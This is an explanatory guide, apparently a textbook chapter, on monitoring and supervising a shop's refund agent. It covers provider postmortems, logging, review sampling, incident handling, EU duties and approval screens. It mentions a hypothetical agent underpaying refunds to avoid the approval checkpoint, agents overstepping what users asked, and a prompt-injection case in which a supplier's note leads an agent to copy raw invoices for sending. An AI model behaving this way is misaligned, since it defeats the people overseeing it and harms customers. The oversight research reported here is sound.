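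The problem with idle sessions was a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the history so the model can see why it made each edit. After an hour without activity, the provider's stored copy of the conversation expires, and processing the whole history again costs more. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, when the user came back, but the software cleared it on every later turn and kept only the latest block. The agent therefore kept working with less and less record of its reasons.

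The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The fault affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Finding the cause took more than a week. The refund agent could easily have a similar fault, because a simulated customer answers at once while a real one may not reply until the evening, so the shop should write a test task with a two-hour pause.

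The instruction to write less capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final answers at 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and saw no decline. Engineers removed lines of the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations only during the investigation, when one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Anthropic had written the instruction because Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, but the drop also appeared with Opus 4.6.

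Anthropic learned of the faults from user reports. It began investigating the reports in early March but couldn't at first distinguish them from the usual complaints, and neither its tests nor its own use of the product reproduced the problems. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms it describes are similar.

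Anthropic plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version and to run a broad suite of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt. Changes that might make the agent less capable will also go through a waiting period and a gradual release. These are reasonable responses to the faults, but Anthropic had no results to report because it announced them at the same time as its account of the faults. The shop can also release one change at a time and keep 5% of customers on the old version for two more weeks. If complaints then rise in both groups, the latest change is probably not the cause.

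### When only the provider has changed something

The shop's agent can also get worse when nobody at the shop has changed it. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees found that a provider's model update could improve or damage an agent whose code, prompts and tools had not changed, which Lyu and colleagues call the "change nothing, change everything" effect. For instance, a new model might interpret "refund the damaged item" more literally and stop asking whether anything else in the parcel had broken.

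Version pinning prevents some of these surprises. Providers often offer a general model name, which they can redirect to a newer version, and an exact name for one fixed version. If the shop uses the exact name, it can choose when to switch versions. The provider can still change its servers, which can affect the output of the same model.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how Claude's answers got worse for some users in August and September 2025. On 5 August, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. After that, their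 later messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

Two more faults appeared in late August. A misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. An update to the code that picks each next word also exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips. To save time, the system used an approximate method to find the most likely words, and the compiler fault sometimes made it drop the most likely one. An earlier workaround had been hiding this fault, but Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem.

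Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released to small groups first, but none of these measures alerted it to the problem. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovered from a single mistake, so the final scores hardly showed the damage. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. As in 2026, persistent complaints from users prompted the investigation. Anthropic's public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the problem as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the routing error began.

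Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and planning to run them continuously on its live systems. The shop can similarly run its regression suite every night against the live model service, even when it has changed nothing. That would reveal a large change but probably not a fault like the early routing error, which would affect about two of 250 trials, or perhaps none if they all went to healthy servers. Simple checks on every live reply, such as looking for characters from an unexpected alphabet, would help catch some of the faults that the nightly run misses.

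### Moving to a new model

Pinning a model version only postpones changing it, because providers eventually retire old models and newer ones may be better or cheaper. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a live system during the past year while keeping the application around it. Of those, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 13% said it took almost none. For 55% of them, the new model did as well as the old one or better. The other 45% had to rework the application after performance dropped, or went back to the old model.

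Anthropic argues that teams with good evaluations can upgrade to a new model in days, while others spend weeks testing. This is plausible, but Anthropic benefits when customers adopt its new models, and the survey results do not compare companies with and without evaluations. Even with good evaluations, teams that train a model further must repeat that training for each new model, which is partly why PayPal decided to do less further training.

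Much of the difficulty comes from the harness. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, told Marshall that engineers fit their software to the model they start with, and a new one may simply behave differently. Box therefore tests models and harnesses in combination. Suppose the shop removes some old workarounds from its harness and gets these invented success rates:

| | Old harness | Trimmed harness |
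|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 82% |
| New model | 88% | 95% |

The shop has to change both the model and the harness to find the best combination. If it changed only the model, it would see a small drop and might go back, and if it trimmed only the harness, it would conclude that the workarounds were essential.

One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that fallbacks built for a weaker model had become "shackles" on a stronger one. The refund agent's rule about rereading the policy before every tool call could hold back a stronger model in the same way. Another interviewee expected context management and fast verification to outlast the next model, but not shallow fixes for a model's weaknesses. In the survey, 67.9% rated separating the lasting parts from these fixes as effective.

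If the shop records, beside each part of the harness, why it exists and which model needed it, the engineers will know which parts to try removing when a new model arrives. The best combination has to pass the whole release rule, and the shop should finish well before the provider retires the old model, because it can't roll back after that.

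## Monitoring the live agent and learning from failures

After full release, the refund agent handles 7,000 runs a week, including many requests that nobody wrote a test task for. Ordinary software monitoring will miss most of its mistakes. Imoh (2026) points out in *What Is AI Observability?* that dashboards may show healthy services while an AI feature gives wrong answers, because every request completed. The shop therefore has to record what the agent does in each run and have people read some of the records.

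### What to record for each run

| Field | Why it matters when something fails |
|---|---|
| Run, order and customer identifiers | Connect the run to a complaint or bank dispute that arrives later |
| Versions of the model, instructions, harness and tools | Show whether the failures began with a release |
| Order record and policy version supplied | Show what the agent could have known |
| Tool calls, with arguments, responses and retries | Separate a bad decision from a broken tool |
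| Permission checks and approval codes | Show which limit let a payment through, and who approved it |
| Outcome in the payment record | Exposes a refund that the agent promised but never made |
| Time, tokens and cost | Reveal loops and repeated attempts |
| Human interventions | Separate the agent's decisions from those of staff |

Human interventions are easy to leave out of the log. Suppose the agent decides 940 of 1,000 requests correctly and staff fix 40 of the other 60. If the log records only the final result, the agent appears to be right 98% of the time, but its own rate is 94%. The shop would then overestimate the agent's accuracy when considering whether to remove the staff checks.

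The fields are also often spread across different systems, such as the payment provider's log, the helpdesk and the harness. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists fragmented logs as a common obstacle. If every system records the same run identifier, staff can match the records from each run.

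*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan et al.) notes that a model's visible reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so the shop should treat the reasoning as a clue and rely on tool calls and outcomes.

### A shared format for traces

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines a common way to record what software does. It records each operation as a span, which has a start time, an end time and a set of named fields. A trace joins the spans from one run. In the cracked kettle example, one span would cover the whole run, and smaller spans inside it would cover each model call and tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* gives the example of an answer that takes 45 seconds. Engineers can use the trace to see whether the model, a slow tool or a series of retries took up the time.

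OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists fields for agents, including the agent's version, the conversation's identifier, the model requested, the model that answered, the tokens used and the type of any error. The shop would add its own fields for the policy version, staff approvals and the payment outcome.

These conventions are not final. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a guide from the infrastructure company TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June and had made no official release there by 21 August. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) found that the project still labelled everything in the repository "Development" in early December. Field names may change, so the shop should keep its recording software on a fixed version and update it deliberately. Companies are adopting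 the format anyway. Anthropic added OpenTelemetry export to its developer platform as a public beta in October, according to *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026).

Providers can use the same field name for different quantities. In Holloran's example, OpenAI's raw count of input tokens includes text cached from an earlier call, while Anthropic's excludes it. For a call with 10,000 input tokens, 9,000 of them cached, OpenAI's count would be 10,000 and Anthropic's 1,000. The convention is to report the total, so engineers who copy Anthropic's figure directly will make its model look far cheaper than it is. They also need to include retries in the span, or a failed call followed by a successful one will look like a single fast call.

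CNCF's *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026) warns that the full output of a coding agent is expensive to store and hard to make sense of. This shop's refund runs are short, so privacy is a bigger concern than storage.

### The privacy cost of keeping transcripts

The OpenTelemetry conventions leave out the text of messages, instructions and tool arguments unless the operator chooses to record it. Holloran supports this default because prompts contain personal data and an outside tracing service probably has looser access controls than the company's database. A refund conversation may include an address, a photograph of someone's kitchen or a mention of the illness that delayed a claim.

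But leaving out the text hides failures that the payment fields wouldn't reveal, such as the false promise about 24 hours in the kettle transcript.

Wang advises companies to decide, before they turn on text capture, what to filter, where the data may go, how long to keep it and who may read it. The shop could send only the structured fields to an outside service and keep full transcripts in its own database for 90 days. Code would mask addresses and phone numbers before reviewers read the transcripts. Keeping transcripts for only 30 days would be better for privacy, but the shop would then have none to explain a bank dispute that arrives in the second month.

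Removing names doesn't make a record anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and details of what an agent did can help an outsider identify the agent's user. So when staff turn a real conversation into a test task, they should change the date, the item and the story as well as the name.

### Signals that can mislead

| Kind of signal | Reassuring reading | What may really be happening | Check |
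|---|---|---|---|
| Service health | 99.9% of requests finish without an error | The agent answers quickly and wrongly | Compare closing messages with the payment record |
| Quality | Customer ratings rise | The agent pays claims it should refuse | Have staff grade random runs |
| Safety | No alarms for a month | The alarm doesn't work | Plant a known violation in a test run each week |
| Business result | Fewer requests go to staff | The agent has stopped asking for help | Count the runs that the rules require it to pass on |

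The escalation rate, the share of runs that the agent passes to staff, is especially easy to misread. Suppose it falls from 15% to 10% after a change to the instructions, so staff get 50 fewer requests a day and customers get faster answers. The agent may have become better at handling unclear cases. But it may also have started offering $100 to customers who are owed $140, which avoids the approval checkpoint and stays within the payment tool's limit.

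Staff can use the order records to tell these explanations apart. Suppose the specification requires the agent to pass a case to staff in 80 runs a day, for example because the refund is above $100. If the agent used to pass 78 of these cases to staff and now passes 35, it is breaking the rules more often. If it still passes 78, the fall in cases passed to staff comes from those where the agent had a choice, and staff can read a sample of them to see whether it chose well.

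Customer ratings may also change because of who answers the survey. One participant in the NIST workshops said that people tend to ignore automatic surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy.

Setting a target for any of these signals makes it less reliable, just as optimising for a grader makes the grader less reliable. The workshop participants discussed this problem, known as Goodhart's law, and the streetlight effect, which is the habit of searching where data is plentiful. For example, a team might track response times because they are easy to collect, and miss customers who gave up after being wrongly refused, because they leave almost no data.

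### Choosing which runs to review

Reading all 7,000 transcripts at five minutes each would take 583 hours a week. If staff read *n* runs chosen at random and a fault affects a share *f* of all runs, the chance of seeing it at least once follows the same formula as pass@k:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

A weekly review of 100 runs has an 87% chance of including a fault that occurs in 2% of runs, and a 10% chance of including one that occurs in 0.1%. Even with the more common fault, there is a 40% chance that staff see it once or not at all, and they might dismiss a single case as bad luck. The rarer fault affects about seven customers a week. After ten weeks it would have affected about 70, and there would still be a 37% chance that nobody had seen it.

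Risk-triggered review means reading runs that are more likely to have gone wrong. The shop could select runs in which the customer wrote back, the refund was just below $100, a tool failed or the conversation was unusually long. Suppose these triggers select 350 runs a week, including five of the seven with the rare fault. Reading 50 of the 350 gives a 54% chance of finding the fault, compared with 5% for 50 runs chosen at random from all runs that week.

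However, triggers find only problems that somebody expected. A customer who accepts a wrong refusal after one polite message wouldn't set off any trigger. The triggered runs also can't show how common a fault is overall, because the shop chose them for being unusual.

A model judge can read every run. At the price Im paid for a small model, judging 7,000 conversations would cost about $8. A judge that passes 90% of good runs and 20% of bad ones, like the one in the earlier grading example, would catch five or six of the seven faulty runs but also flag about 700 good ones. Staff would need almost 60 hours to read all the flagged runs. Asking the judge narrower questions would reduce the false alarms, and the shop should recheck the judge's error rates on live runs.

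A reasonable plan is to review 100 runs a week, 50 chosen at random and 50 chosen by triggers, including the judge's flags. The random half still has a 64% chance of revealing a fault that occurs in 2% of runs, and it gives an unbiased estimate of how often the agent fails. Code should check every run for anything it can test reliably, such as a confirmation without a payment. Participants in the NIST workshops had not yet settled how human reviewers and model judges should divide the work as a product grows.

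### When customers, data and tools change

An agent can start failing when its surroundings change, even if its software stays the same. Researchers call this drift. After Christmas, for example, more requests come from people who received a gift and have no order number. A supplier may rename a field in its data, or a tool may start returning amounts in a different currency. Some dishonest customers may also discover the $100 limit.

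A change in the mix of requests can look like a decline in the agent's performance. Suppose the agent handles 96% of routine requests correctly and 80% of gift requests. If gift requests rise from 5% to 25% of the total, its overall success rate falls from 95% to 92%, though it is no worse at either kind. Rolling back to an older version would be pointless, and the shop would do better to improve how the agent handles gift requests or send them to staff until January.

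To notice such changes, the shop can record an ordinary month as a baseline and compare it with each week's mix of item types, couriers and payment methods, and with each week's tool error rate. The nightly regression run can't replace this comparison, because the suite's simulated customers and couriers stay the same when the real ones change.

In their work on reliability engineering, Pan and colleagues treat test evidence as expired once the model, data or tools change. The shop can keep a list of events that require retesting the affected parts, such as a new refund policy, a new courier or an update to the payment tool. The list covers only changes that someone reports, so the weekly comparison is still necessary.

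### Outcomes that arrive weeks later

Some mistakes take weeks to appear. A customer may dispute a charge with the bank in the second month, or the shop may discover that one person claimed for the same broken kettle under three names. Rao and colleagues cite a finding that correct answers for live runs are often delayed, expensive or unavailable.

The delay makes new versions look better than old ones. Suppose 1% of runs eventually lead to a dispute, and the disputes arrive evenly over 60 days. A version that has been live for 30 days has handled runs that are 15 days old on average, so only a quarter of their disputes have arrived. Its dispute rate will appear to be 0.25%, while an equally good older version's will appear to be 1%. The shop should compare runs of the same age, for example by counting disputes within 30 days of each run and leaving out runs younger than that.

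A month is too long to wait to catch a serious fault, so staff also need to grade recent runs. Wrong refusals need particular attention because many never show any later sign of being wrong. Each week, the shop's staff can decide 20 randomly chosen refusals again, using the original evidence and without seeing the agent's reasons.

### One failure, from alert to regression task

Suppose a courier that carries 10% of the shop's parcels, many of them from abroad, changes its data feed on a Monday afternoon. The delivery date field now contains the date the parcel left the warehouse, about ten days before it arrived. The agent starts telling customers that they have missed the 14-day deadline. No tool returns an error, and the agent's explanations match the order record, so the code checks and the model judge pass them.

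The shop counts refusals for lateness separately for each courier. This courier normally accounts for about six a day out of 100 runs, and an alert goes off at 15. Chance alone would set it off about once in three years, but a shop that watched 50 such counts would get a false alarm about every three weeks. On Tuesday the count reaches 18. The total for all couriers rises from about 60 to 72. That happens by chance about twice a month, so the total alone would probably not have raised concern.

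**Containment.** On Wednesday morning, the engineer on duty reads five of the refusals. In two of them, the customer insists that the parcel came last week. She doesn't know the cause yet, but to limit the harm she changes a setting so that all late claims go to staff, which gives them about 70 more requests a day. A rollback wouldn't help because nobody has changed the agent, and stopping every run would delay hundreds of customers with no late claim. She also saves the transcripts and the raw courier data.

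**Correcting harm.** Staff search the log by courier, date and reason, and find 26 refusals since Monday afternoon. They check these against the courier's tracking page and find that 17 of the customers had reported the damage in time. The shop apologises to all 17 and refunds them without waiting for complaints, since many of them believed the agent and would not have written again. Staff can do this search only if the log records the reason for each refusal.

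**Cause analysis.** Pan and colleagues divide failures of AI systems into four levels, and a serious incident can involve several of them.

| Level | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Technical component | Did the model, the data or a tool fail? | The delivery date changed its meaning |
| Operational loop | Did the agent skip a check or ask for help too late? | The order record contained a tracking scan dated after the supposed delivery, and the agent ignored the conflict |
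| Agent's conduct | Did it exceed its authority? | No |
| Network and governance | Did the organisation or the links between systems fail? | The courier had announced the change to an email address that nobody read |

If the shop blamed only the courier, the same thing could happen with the next supplier. The engineers change the harness to compare the delivery date with the last tracking scan and send any conflict to staff. The head of customer service makes one person responsible for supplier notices.

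In the new regression task, a customer reports a cracked kettle. The test clock starts on 20 March, as in the shop's other tasks. The order record gives 26 February as the delivery date, but the last tracking scan is from 8 March. The agent passes if it sends staff one request that mentions both dates, and neither refuses nor pays the claim. In a companion task, both dates are 26 February and the customer wrongly insists that delivery was on 8 March. The agent should refuse that claim, which checks that it hasn't started sending every late claim to staff.

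The corrected version then goes through the release rule. After that, the engineer returns late claims to the agent and watches the courier's count for two weeks before closing the incident.

Participants in the NIST workshops noted a lack of guidance on reporting and responding to incidents, and one said the plan was unclear once monitoring found an anomaly. The shop should decide beforehand who receives each alert, what that person may switch off and who contacts the customers.

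### Official guidance and legal duties

The NIST report is the main official American work on monitoring deployed AI. Rao and colleagues based it on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025, with participants from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. They divide monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The refund agent's dashboard would mostly cover the first two. Whether customers understand that they can reach a person falls under human factors, which the researchers think may be relatively unexplored.

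Their report mostly lists unsolved problems. Participants repeatedly said that they had no trusted standards for what to monitor or how, and that suitable measures depend heavily on the job. The researchers also point to a White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, which refers to continuous monitoring requirements for federal agencies but doesn't bind a private shop. The guidance from Singapore and the Five Eyes agencies, described earlier, also asks deployers to monitor their agents and keep logs, but it isn't legally binding.

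The European Union's AI Act imposes duties after release, but the most demanding ones cover only high-risk systems. Under Article 72, the provider of such a system must collect and review data on the system's performance in use and respond to the findings, according to *EU AI Act · Article 72* (agentliability-eu.pages.dev). The article connects to separate duties to report serious incidents and to duties for companies that use the system. The provider must base its monitoring on a written plan and, where relevant, analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, according to the text at springlex.netlify.app.

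The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of 8 July 2026, has postponed these duties. It entered into force on 27 July, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The current dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

| Applies from | Duty | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Yes, if it serves customers in the EU |
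| 2 December 2027 | Monitoring and incident reporting for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | Probably not |
| 2 August 2028 | The same for AI in regulated products covered by the Act's Annex I | No |

The other duties were delayed, but companies using chatbots still had to disclose their use to customers from August, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026).

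The shop probably has no duty under the EU's AI Act to run a formal monitoring system for this agent, because refund decisions are not among the high-risk examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Those examples include scoring exams, sorting job applications and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. The shop's duties could change if it let the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, because the agent might then be judging their creditworthiness. Data-protection law applies to the transcripts either way.

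## Supervising the agent while it works

The shop learns about mistakes from logs and weekly reviews after they happen. To stop a wrong $400 refund, a person needs the right information before the money is sent. Companies often call this keeping a "human in the loop", but the phrase covers four different jobs.

| Job | Knowledge needed | Time needed | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an action beforehand | The refund policy and the evidence for this claim | A few minutes while the customer waits | Refuse the payment or ask for more evidence |
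| Watching and interrupting | What a normal run looks like and what the agent has already done | Steady attention, or an alert that arrives before the harm | Pause one run or all of them |
| Reviewing finished work | What the right result would have been | Longer, since nobody is waiting | Correct the result and report the fault |
| Changing the rules | Patterns across many runs, and why each rule exists | Days, including new trials | Change the policy, the limits or the harness |

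An experienced support worker can approve refunds but shouldn't be able to raise the $100 limit to shorten the queue. The head of customer service can change the limit but may know too little about a particular customer's claim to approve the refund.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person is not a meaningful control if they get the wrong evidence or step in after the change that matters. They also need a way to judge the action that doesn't depend on the agent, and the power to stop it. A worker who is alerted after a refund has reached the bank is only reviewing finished work.

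### What developers do in practice

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All 17 used agents for professional work at least once a week, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

They did much of their supervision before the agent started. Some wrote standing instructions and lists of things the agent must never delete, while others left the default settings alone. They also drafted plans with the agent and split the work into small pieces they could test separately. Afterwards they reviewed the code, which was the work they talked about most. They rarely watched the agent work, probably because the small tasks finished quickly.

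The developers had trouble at each stage. Before a task, they didn't know how much detail the agent needed. If it went wrong midway, correcting it often failed, and one had to stop, rewrite the prompt and start again. Reviewing the code was slow because they hadn't written it. One spent a long time understanding a program just to change something like a font size. After each fix, they felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

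To cope, the developers relied on four rules of thumb.

| Rule of thumb | When it fails |
|---|---|
| If the plan is good, the work is good | The agent departs from its plan |
| If the tests pass, the code is correct | The tests leave something out, such as security |
| A quick look will reveal any problem | The fault is small or spread over several files |
| In unfamiliar territory, trust the agent | The developer can't recognise a mistake |

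One developer, for example, released a feature written in Go a month after first learning the programming language, and judged that the lines "looked legit". Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations because nobody can check everything an agent does. The interviews show that skilled people use these shortcuts, but they don't measure how many errors people miss as a result.

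A larger survey found that developers who check an agent's code don't necessarily check its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers it was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

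Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make people more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. However, developers who compared the old and new versions of the code line by line were less likely to approve four of the seven action types without close review. All these figures are self-reported, and the sample was not representative.

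Of the developers, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, mainly because it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% had interrupted because of a risky command. Anthropic's usage data for Claude Code, as summarised in jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, show that people interrupt more as they gain experience, and the rate rises from 5% to about 9%. Since experienced users also approve fewer steps one by one, as noted earlier, some seem to be watching for trouble instead. But several people interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because it took too much time or attention.

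### The argument that agents weaken their supervisors

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that these habits will get worse because "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more steps than a person can follow, so the person starts approving by habit. The person also gets less practice at the work the agent now does, and so becomes worse at judging the results. Developers may then use the approvals as evidence of success when they train the next model, which would reward confident summaries that are easy to approve.

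The argument builds on research into older kinds of automation. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris described how people who only monitor a system lose track of what is happening, and so perform worse when they have to step in.

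The evidence about AI agents is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of deskilling among doctors who used AI during colonoscopies, a brain-activity study of people writing essays with a chatbot, and developers' own accounts, including the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. None of this evidence covers whether people's judgement declines over several years of supervising agents. The training loop is a plausible risk, but nobody has yet demonstrated it. Still, if the shop's staff only approve refunds, new employees may never learn how to question a customer about a doubtful claim.

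The proposed remedies are changes to both the software and working conditions. The software can prompt reviewers to enter their own decision before it shows the agent's, group related actions so that people can judge them together, and prompt reviewers to state what assumption an approval depends on. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them do some of the work without AI and stop rewarding them for speed. They can also track warning signs, such as a reviewer who spends less and less time on each request but approves just as many. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the data to judge staff rather than to improve the process.

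Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. That is a good reason to think adaptation will lag, but not that it will fail. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that people often skip explanations or trust them too much, and that no interface can fix an exhausting shift. The third is that better-aligned models will make supervision unnecessary. They reply that nobody has shown this, and that training on tired people's approvals could make models worse.

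A harder objection is that software may already be better than people at approving routine actions.

### What a high approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic suspects that many people approve commands by reflex, which it calls approval fatigue. But most commands are probably harmless, and people may reject a safe plan because they want something else.

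The approval rate alone can't show whether the agent's proposals are good or the reviewers are inattentive. Two teams at the shop could each approve 970 of 1,000 refund requests, one because the proposals were good and the other because its reviewers weren't paying attention.

| | Careful team | Inattentive team |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds proposed | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong refunds rejected | 18 | 20 |
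| Good refunds rejected | 12 | 10 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Wrong refunds paid | 2 | 80 |

The shop can use seeded errors to tell the teams apart. It plants requests it knows are wrong among the real ones and counts how many the reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of fake threats onto X-rays of real bags.

Anthropic tested how well people review permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers in a purpose-built coding environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did nothing. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check called auto mode, in which a model judges each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

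These results helped justify a change Anthropic was making to its own product. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, so they may have cared less than real users. Part of the decline could reflect who reached 50 prompts, because people who approve quickly see more prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports another experiment, in which people who had to approve actions as they came up rejected about 60% of those that went beyond what the user had asked for. Catch rates depend heavily on the task and setting, so the shop should measure its own.

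This result affects the $100 limit because the earlier break-even calculation assumed that reviewers catch three-quarters of wrong refunds. If they caught only 13.6% and still took three minutes per request, a checkpoint would pay for itself only for refunds above about $550.

Suppose staff receive 50 real approval requests each working day, and the shop adds one with a deliberate error. After eight weeks, staff have caught 30 of the 40 planted errors, or 75%, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 86%. If a second check confirms that 30 of the real refunds they rejected were wrong, then about 40 real refunds were probably wrong (30 / 0.75), and staff approved about ten of them.

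This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones. The shop should therefore base them on past mistakes, such as a claim for the wrong item in an order. The system must refuse to pay a planted request even if someone approves it. Staff should know that the test exists, but not which requests are planted. If an employee misses an error, the shop should try giving them a break or improving the screen before it complains about them.

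Even an attentive reviewer can miss errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. Ten of the 12 got the wrong answer in a task that involved working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Elsewhere, one participant trusted an incorrect log entry and believed a shopping cart held three items when it held two.

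### Approving every action or only the important ones

If staff had to approve every tool call, the refund agent would send them about 3,000 prompts a day, mostly for identity checks and confirmations. If they approved only refunds above $100, they might get 50. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people can't approve every action an agent takes in a long, complex chain of steps, and recommends setting approval points based on risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

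Checking only at the end can also waste time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modelled when to check as a trade-off between time spent checking and time spent redoing work after an error. They had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes. With checks at the points set by the model, tasks took 13.5% less time than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. But the model counts only time, so it would not by itself put a check before an irreversible payment.

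Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent freely read files and edit those within the project, where developers can undo changes, but sends riskier actions to the automated check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version of the check blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the missed cases, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

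Letting users write their own rules in advance may be less safe than asking them to approve each action. Among the first 94 participants in the experiment on permission policies, user-written rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approval at the time of each action, and 19 points less than an automatic mode. People writing rules have to imagine the cases the rules will cover instead of judging a specific action. The results imply that individual approval blocked about six points more overreach than the automatic mode, the reverse of Anthropic's finding, but the groups were too small to show which works better.

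On balance, these results support the shop's existing division of work between code and staff. That division makes what the staff see more important, because a request that looks harmless can be the last step in something forbidden.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so an approval prompt that shows only this step gives no reason to refuse.

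The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, with 20 people using each one. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
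| The same facts, organised around the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the effect may have helped further, but the 95% interval for that comparison ran from 20 points better to four points worse. It made no difference for violations that depended on several linked steps. Real reviewers would see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, so they could more easily stop paying attention.

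### A new approval screen for refunds

Suppose the shop's first approval screen reads "The agent requests a $140 refund for a damaged coffee machine", with one button to approve and another to reject. The reviewer can't tell from this whether the claim is true or whether the policy covers it. Hossain and colleagues recommend restating the user's restriction, showing the exact action, describing its combined effect and linking each statement to evidence. The shop's version could look like this:

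| Part | What the reviewer sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "It arrived dented and won't turn on." Received 20 March | The customer's message |
| Rule | Customers must report damage within 14 days of delivery | The policy in force on the order date |
| Evidence | Delivered 14 March. Last tracking scan 14 March. Two photographs. No video of the fault | Order record, courier data and attachments, each with a link |
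| Action | Refund $140 to the card used for the order | The exact payment request |
| Effect | Refunds on this order will total $140 out of $140. This is the customer's second refund in 30 days. Staff can't reverse the payment | Payment records |

Code fills in every line, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of its own work. The screen also shows which evidence is missing. Here, the photographs can confirm the dent but not that the machine won't turn on, and the reviewer may decide that the dent is enough.

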